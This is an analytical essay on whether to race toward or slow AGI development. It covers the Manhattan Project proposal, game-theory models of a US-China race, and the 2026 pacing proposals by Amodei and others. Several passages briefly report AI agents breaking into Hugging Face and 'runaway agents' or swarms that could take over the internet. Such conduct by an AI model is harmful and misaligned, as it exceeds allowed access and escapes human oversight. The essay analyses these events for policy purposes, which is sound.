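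By 1992 the institute had machines with up to 512 processors that roughly met the lower end of the speed target. One of its programs settled some open questions in algebra. But none of the machines could hold a conversation, and the companies saw little market for them. The ministry eventually offered the software free to anyone.

Speed helped less than the planners had hoped. If ten rules can apply at every step, a machine a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time, because three more steps multiply the possibilities by 1,000. People also had to write the facts and rules by hand, and they can't put most of what they know about language or pictures into rules. Meanwhile ordinary computers improved so fast that a cheap workstation could soon do much of what the special hardware did.

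The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan by the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, to spend about $1 billion over a decade. DARPA promised a driverless army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help run naval battles. The vehicle could follow a road slowly but had trouble with shadows, and DARPA dropped it before the decade was over. Some of the money went to Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers trained a small neural network to steer a van from pictures of roads. That network was much closer to today's AI than the hand-written rules in most of the programme.

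The Japanese and American governments both got much of the hardware they paid for. They couldn't buy general AI because nobody knew how to build it, and Japan's ten-year plan made it hard to change methods. The Americans had also spent heavily to counter a Japanese lead that never appeared.

The lesson is weaker now because researchers have a method that improves predictably with spending. In 2020 a team at OpenAI found that using ten times as much computing reduced a language model's prediction error by about 11 percent, and that this held over a very wide range of computing. Logic programming never had a trend like that. A government today could be fairly confident that its money would buy some improvement. But lower prediction error doesn't guarantee good medical research, and the trend could stop before it reaches AGI.

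Spending has also grown. In 2026 the four big technology firms together spend $400 million about every five hours, or the inflation-adjusted equivalent about every half a day. So Japan's failure is poor evidence that a huge programme would fail today, and better evidence against letting a ministry choose one technique and stick to it for ten years.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for national security. On 19 November 2024 the Commission published 32 recommendations. In the first, MeriTalk reported, it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. Without naming a budget, the Commission asked for Congress to offer AI and data-centre companies multiyear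 contracts and for the Pentagon to give the project's orders top priority with suppliers.

This is about as close as an official body has come to the priority claim, but the Commission's main reason was rivalry, not disease or poverty. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. The argument goes like this:

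1. China will build AGI whether or not the United States does.
2. The first country to have it will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. It is better for the United States to have that advantage than China.
4. A large public programme would make the United States more likely to be first.

Jones and Bostrom compare building the machine with not building it, or with building it later. But if the first step is right, and China would run the same 10 percent risk of killing everyone, the United States can't avoid that risk by holding back. The choice then depends on how much safer or more dangerous the world would be if the United States, rather than China, built the machine first.

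The Commission gave little evidence for the first step. Its statement that the two countries are "neck and neck", quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, is about important technologies in general. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they are aiming for AGI, but that isn't the same as a state project to get it first. A Chinese official could also make the same argument about the United States, with an American crash programme as the best evidence.

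### How far the bomb is a good comparison

The original Manhattan Project began with the same fear. Physicists who had fled Europe thought Germany might build an atomic bomb, and nobody could be sure that American restraint would stop Germany. The two projects are also similar industrially, since both need enormous plants and a lot of electricity.

The fear turned out to be wrong. Germany had decided in 1942 against an all-out effort, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that it was not close to building a bomb. The Manhattan Project carried on anyway. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because the German threat had gone. A crash programme creates jobs, budgets and momentum, so a government that starts one because of a rival may not stop when the rival falls behind.

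The project also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union. Soviet spies inside it passed on the design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy. The United States had been the only nuclear power for four years but couldn't turn this into lasting control over the Soviet Union. That counts against the second step of the argument, although a superintelligence might be a much greater advantage than a few dozen bombs.

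Other differences make AGI a worse candidate for a crash programme:

- By the end of 1942 physicists had a working chain reaction and knew fairly well what a bomb would do. Nobody can say exactly when a system becomes AGI, or what it will do then.
- A bomb has no aims of its own, so its builders didn't have to solve alignment.
- Nobody else in America was going to pay for the bomb. At its peak the project took about 0.4 percent of US output, which would be roughly $125 billion a year today. On Goldman Sachs's estimate, US investment in AI in 2026 is more than four times that.

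With that much investment already under way, a public programme would have to provide something the companies can't, such as much better protection of their models from spies. That would be a reason to spend on security, but it's hard to see why it would require a race.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a rival would try to stop such a programme. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Suppose the United States gathers its best researchers and chips in a huge guarded compound in the desert. China would see it from space. If the project succeeded, China might be at America's mercy, and if the Americans lost control of their machine, China might be destroyed along with everyone else. China would therefore have a strong reason to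 stop the project before either could happen.

A state that felt threatened by a rival's AI project could send spies to steal the work or quietly corrupt a training run, or have hackers attack the power supply or cooling. As a last resort, it could fire missiles at the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it roughly describes the present situation, and they want governments to make it stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities. They still want the United States to compete by building more chip factories at home and tightening control over who gets advanced chips.

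Critics doubt that this would work like nuclear deterrence. A dangerous training run is harder to recognise than a missile launch because it can look much like the run before it. If the decisive step is a better algorithm, rivals may see no sign of it. Sabotage may also cause only a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges and probably set the country's nuclear programme back by about a year. AI developers can also keep copies of a model in places that are unlikely to be bombed.

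A more serious problem is that a country trying to stop a rival's superintelligence has to attack before the rival succeeds, on whatever evidence it has. This rewards early attacks, and a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers. By contrast, nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side can hit back after an attack, so neither has to act on a suspicion.

Even so, these objections do little to support the Manhattan Project proposal. One famous compound is a much easier target than models and chips spread across many companies' data centres. And a programme too secret or too deep underground to sabotage would frighten a rival more.

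### When rushing makes sense for each and hurts both

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out the race as a game between two states. Whichever deploys AGI first is the leader and pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. On average they get:

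leader = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, because waiting doesn't protect the follower from a disaster that the leader causes. It therefore cancels when a state compares leading with following. As long as *S* is below a half, leading is better if:

*V* > *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)π)

*D* doesn't appear here at all. But leading is better than a world in which nobody deploys only if:

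*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ ((1 − *S*)π)

Between these two values is what Tan calls the "suicide region". A state there deploys first although it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose even more as the follower. A larger *D* raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one alone, so the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. The region exists whenever *D* > *SI* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)), so if the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), any catastrophe that is possible at all is enough. (The paper prints a different condition and gets one sign wrong, but the two limits are right.)

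Tan points out that nuclear war is different because a state that doesn't strike first is safe as long as its rival doesn't strike either. The harm from a disaster therefore doesn't cancel out of the state's decision, and it deters the state from striking.

In an invented example, the cost is 8, the chance of safe AGI is 80 percent, the cost of catastrophe is 500 for each state, and *S* is zero.

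| Value of safe AGI | Leader gets | Follower gets | Both together | What suits each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −104 | −100 | −204 | Hold back |
| 100 | −28 | −100 | −128 | Rush only if the rival is likely to |
| 200 | 52 | −100 | −48 | Rush whatever the rival does |
| 300 | 132 | −100 | 32 | Rush whatever the rival does |

The suicide region runs from 10 to 135. Between 135 and 260, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 200, for example, each state does better by rushing, whatever the other does. If both rush and each has an even chance of winning, each can expect (52 − 100) ÷ 2 = −24, whereas each would get zero if both held back.

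At 100, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it is sure the rival will hold back, it should hold back too, since zero is better than −28. Assuming again an even chance when both rush, rushing is the better choice only if the state thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to rush. That threshold rises to 78 percent if the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 500. A worse catastrophe therefore deters rushing, as long as each side has some doubt about what the other will do.

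This conflicts with Tan's conclusion that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. He argues that the race has already begun, so each state should assume the other will rush. He contrasts this with a RAND study in which both sides can settle into restraint if they choose before the race starts. Which model fits depends on whether the two governments have already started racing, and the Commission assumes an answer in the first step of its argument.

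Each state has even more reason to seek the lead if it thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose each puts the chance of safety at 80 percent for its own AGI and only 70 percent for its rival's. Leading then looks better by a further 500 × 0.1 = 50, and this bonus grows with the size of the catastrophe. Tan finds similar reasoning among the heads of American AI companies, who say they must be at the front because others would be less careful, though they can't all be right about that.

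### Changing the payoffs

One of the two ways out that Tan considers is a deposit that the leader loses if it deploys an unsafe system. To stop every launch that is bad for the two states combined, the deposit must be twice each state's loss from a catastrophe, or 1,000 in the example. Tan's verbal description of the scheme is stricter, because the leader loses the deposit for any launch without a safety certificate, and under that rule 200 would be enough. Either version would need an authority that could hold money from the United States and China and refuse to return it.

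In the other, the leader promises the follower a share of the gains. The share must be at least:

*S* = (1 − π)*D* ÷ (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)

With the same numbers, the result is 100 ÷ 208, or 48 percent. A promise to share could work in principle, but a country with a decisive advantage could break it. The promise matters less if later arrivals would get a fair share anyway, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb.

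The threat of sabotage also changes the payoffs. Suppose a rival can stop a project before it does any good or harm, and the leader still loses the 8 it spent. If AGI is worth 200, rushing against a rival that holds back stops being worthwhile only if sabotage works at least 87 percent of the time, so occasional delays wouldn't be enough. A smaller prize or a higher cost would lower that threshold.

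Tan expects inspections to calm the early part of a race, because a state that can see its rival is years away has time to be careful. Inspections could intensify the race near the end, if the state that is behind learns it is about to lose and launches whatever it has. He also doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. The break-ins of 2026 were a mild test of this, and in the months afterwards the two governments agreed to talk, but neither has agreed to build more slowly.

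### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Congress hasn't set up the AGI project that the Commission proposed. The White House still talks about a race, and its 2025 plan to win it contains more than 90 federal measures, according to a White House fact sheet reported in 1news.az's *Белый дом*. The Commission's second report since proposing the project came out on 18 November 2026 with 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists AI, chips and data security as its main subjects. The report found that China still has a significant shortage of computing power, mostly because of American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission* (2026).

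The House committees that investigated Chinese AI models are more worried. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models perform close to the best American ones, cost less and are already widely used across the American economy. It also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. These findings come from politicians who favour a hard line on China, but if the last one is even half right, it weakens the case for a crash programme. Suppose an American programme brings AGI forward by 12 months, and copying brings China's forward by 8. The United States has gained only 4 months on its rival, and everyone has lost most of a year of preparation. Better protection for American models might gain the same 4 months without losing any preparation time.

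The two governments have also begun to talk, holding their first AI dialogue just before President Xi's visit to Washington in September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At the summit they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The governments are also setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. That could matter a good deal if runaway agents from one country ever break into the other's systems, since the victim might mistake the intrusion for the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

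Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to stay under human control at all times, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it.

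The rivalry over chips continued that week. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence. Bessent said these buyers were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

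Export controls are a cheaper way to stay ahead than a Manhattan Project, and they don't speed up the development of dangerous systems. They improve safety only if the United States uses its lead to be careful, and the six-month lead that MIRI's researchers estimate would be too short for the pause in Bostrom's model. The controls also look hostile to the Chinese government and give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the controls useless.

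Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, has become more worried about the technology itself. VOA quotes an essay of 22 November in which he finds it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. If he is right, it matters much less which country builds one first, and the third step of the rivalry argument fails along with the others. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. At home, his administration relies on a voluntary accord with the companies and met its signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

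Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. On the numbers above, if AGI is worth 100 and a catastrophe is a loss of 500, the dialogue would be enough if it convinced each side that the chance of the other rushing was below 44 percent. If AGI is worth 200, no amount of trust is enough, and the two governments would need an agreement they could enforce.

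## The 2026 proposals to slow development

In 2026 many of the people building general AI began to argue that society should build it more slowly. They accept that it would be enormously valuable and that companies can probably build it. But they think the risk depends on the pace, and that going too fast could make an otherwise acceptable project reckless.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers came from Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta and included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing'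 of development*, 2026).

The signers wanted a way to slow down if it became necessary, not an immediate slowdown, so even someone who thinks the present pace is fine could sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that without preparation, governments and companies would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", but didn't specify who would decide when.

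### Amodei's three steps

In September Dario Amodei went further and said the slowdown should start now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
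3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

### Why wait for something so valuable?

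Amodei stands by his hopes for medicine, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he accepts that delay would do real harm. But that harm has a limit. Even if AI could prevent all of the world's roughly 62 million deaths a year from the day it arrived, a two-year delay would lead to about 124 million deaths. On average, that is as bad as a 1.6 percent chance of killing 8 billion people. If the risk of killing everyone were 10 percent, two years of safety work would only have to lower it to 8.4 percent to offset those deaths.

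Amodei now favours slowing down, but he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone in a serious way. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have faults that researchers can learn from. Bostrom's model also supports a pause late in development for this reason.

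The break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face helped change Amodei's mind. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet. He also thinks AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build its successors.

By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the speedup at his own company mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If the same is true elsewhere, limiting how much AI can improve AI would leave most of the recent acceleration unaffected. Amodei could answer that automation's share is likely to grow, and Pachocki expects AI-driven research to bring a surge of advances as soon as 2027.

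Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic is one of the leading AI companies, and a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would help it keep that position. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public when he published the essay, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. This interest is a good reason to judge Anthropic by what it does, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

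### Endorsements, refusals and the White House accord

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Neither endorsed the whole plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about Amodei's main worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

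President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls this a light regulatory approach.

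None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models, so people who don't want to slow down can easily sign the accord. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" and praised its controls and audits, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Jensen Huang's Nvidia sells the chips companies use to train models, and nothing in the accord would reduce its sales.

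### Pauses in training

Some companies did delay their own work. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next leading model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to work such as alignment. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and would extend the training delay if safety work hadn't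 progressed enough by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

But on 9 November Anthropic had announced two improved models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so it was still improving its current generation while delaying the next.

Outsiders can check some of these commitments much more easily than others:

| Commitment | Evidence by early December | What is harder to check |
|---|---|---|
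| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Six researchers from the evaluation group METR had worked there since mid-October | Whether they see everything they need |
| Pause in training at OpenAI | Altman's own account | What stopped, and for how long |
| Later pretraining at Anthropic | Amodei's announcement | Whether the model would otherwise have been ready for training in November |
| White House accord | A public text with signatures | Whether each company's controls work |

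The evaluators provide the strongest evidence, because they work for a separate organisation and could contradict the company. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports their number and start date. However, thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

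### A speed limit for self-improvement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. After training a powerful new model, they would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop a more capable one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, with an exemption for safety research.

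How much a wait slows a company depends on how long the company takes to build each model. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if it couldn't start on the next one until the wait was over.

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 3 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 4 |

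A 14-day wait hardly matters if building each generation takes six months, but a 90-day wait would limit even an extremely fast AI to about four generations a year. Amodei reasonably compares the idea to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, since the wait matters most when the feedback is strongest. Real waits, however, would slow progress less than the table suggests, because staff and older models could keep working on the next generation while they wait.

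Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waits are too short and that progress could still accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The table supports his view, since four generations a year is twice as many as two, and the rule doesn't limit how much each generation can improve. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Democrats will control Congress from January, which makes some kind of law more likely, but Trump could veto it.

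### Measuring the pace

Companies can't agree on a limit unless they can measure how far each has got. Pachocki proposed a measure on 22 November. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, or token. Developers can test it on text it hasn't seen and calculate:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's test uses the company's internal code, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the scores. The probabilities below are calculated from the formula.

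| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What appeared at about this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that nobody will go below until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would then set a lower limit. He admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. That uncertainty is a reason to lower the limit in small steps.

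Log-perplexity also misses much of the progress in AI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same, although almost three years of progress separated them. Most of that progress came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit based only on log-perplexity would have allowed nearly all of it.

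Comparing different companies' models is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same file. One splits it into 1,000 tokens and averages 0.80 on each, for a total of 800. The other splits it into 900 larger tokens, so the same total gives an average of 0.89. That gap is bigger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Companies could agree to divide by the length of the text instead, but they would still need a shared test that none of them had trained on.

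Aguirre admits that his proposed limit on computing power would weaken over time. Reportedly, no other developer had agreed to Pachocki's measure when he proposed it.

### Auditors, antitrust law and foreign rivals

Somebody also has to check the measurements. Amodei points out that some banks have official supervisors working alongside their staff. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the White House accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. If an auditor does find a serious problem, somebody needs the power to act on it. The accord gives that job to the company's own board, whereas Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block training or deployment.

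Coordination between competitors may be illegal. Amodei says only that some useful forms of it are "legally challenging", and he probably has antitrust law in mind. American law restricts agreements between competitors to produce less or delay products, because cartels use such agreements to raise prices. If six companies agreed to train smaller models for safety, a court might suspect that they were also saving money. A company that slowed down on its own would avoid this problem but risk falling behind. A law that applied to all of them would avoid both problems.

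Checking compliance in another country is even harder. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use. But Amodei's waiting period restricts what a company does with a model it already has, and the company could use the same chips to serve customers one day and improve the model's successor the next. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to see what the company's systems were doing, probably from inside the company. American companies are reluctant to give American evaluators that much access, so it's hard to imagine them giving it to Chinese ones. The new dialogue between Washington and Beijing is far from such an arrangement.

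### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm, most of which concern timing, displacement to other developers, accumulated computing power, concentration of control, or permanence.

A pause can start too early, when researchers have little to study and the public may lose patience before the dangerous period arrives, or too late, when a company may already be running a dangerous system internally. Amodei responds that current models can teach researchers a great deal but can't yet build their successors alone. The 2026 break-ins support the first claim, since they revealed real faults to study. There is little evidence yet on how much a few weeks of study can achieve. Anthropic has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to Punto Informatico, but that count doesn't show how serious they were or whether the next model will be better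 aligned.

Slowing down careful developers could also leave the lead to less careful ones. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay. These releases can't have been a response to Anthropic's training delay, which became public on 30 November, but they show that Amodei's call in September hadn't stopped Google from releasing models quickly. Amodei replies that good practices spread. He says that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety policy, the rivals become much more interested in it. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is some evidence for this, although admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

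China is a bigger obstacle to a delay as long as Amodei wants. He estimates American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a year or two would use up all of it. So the full delay would need either Chinese cooperation or controls that slowed China as well. Amodei wants both, though export controls make Chinese cooperation less likely. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, which would make the problem easier.

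Companies could keep buying chips during a pause and then make one large jump when it ended. If a company's computing power doubled every year, a two-year halt in training would let it use four times as much for its next model. On the trend that OpenAI's researchers found in 2020, this would reduce prediction errors by about 7 percent in one step, nearly as much as the 8 percent between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People would have less chance to notice problems at the levels in between. Amodei's plan partly avoids this because companies would keep training, and Pachocki's series of limits would make them stop again after a small step. But the danger is real, since the big technology firms had not cut their data centre plans by the end of October.

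Rules that slow AI could also give a few people too much control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects big companies with many lawyers to shape the rules and keep competitors out. Anthropic's record gives this some support. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the only federal bill the company has backed would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says states should be free to pass stronger rules and companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These protections would be useful if Anthropic lobbied for them. Amodei could add that uncontrolled self-improvement might concentrate power even more, by putting one company far ahead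 of everyone else, including its government.

Finally, a temporary pause could become permanent. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could extend the waiting period, and officials might keep extending it because they would get the blame for a disaster but not for a cure that came late. So far the pressure seems to have been in the other direction. Anthropic's delay is for at least six weeks, and the company announced new models during it. Lawmakers could guard against a permanent pause by making any pause expire unless they voted to renew it. But a fixed end date would give companies another reason to stockpile chips and start a very large training run the day the pause ended.
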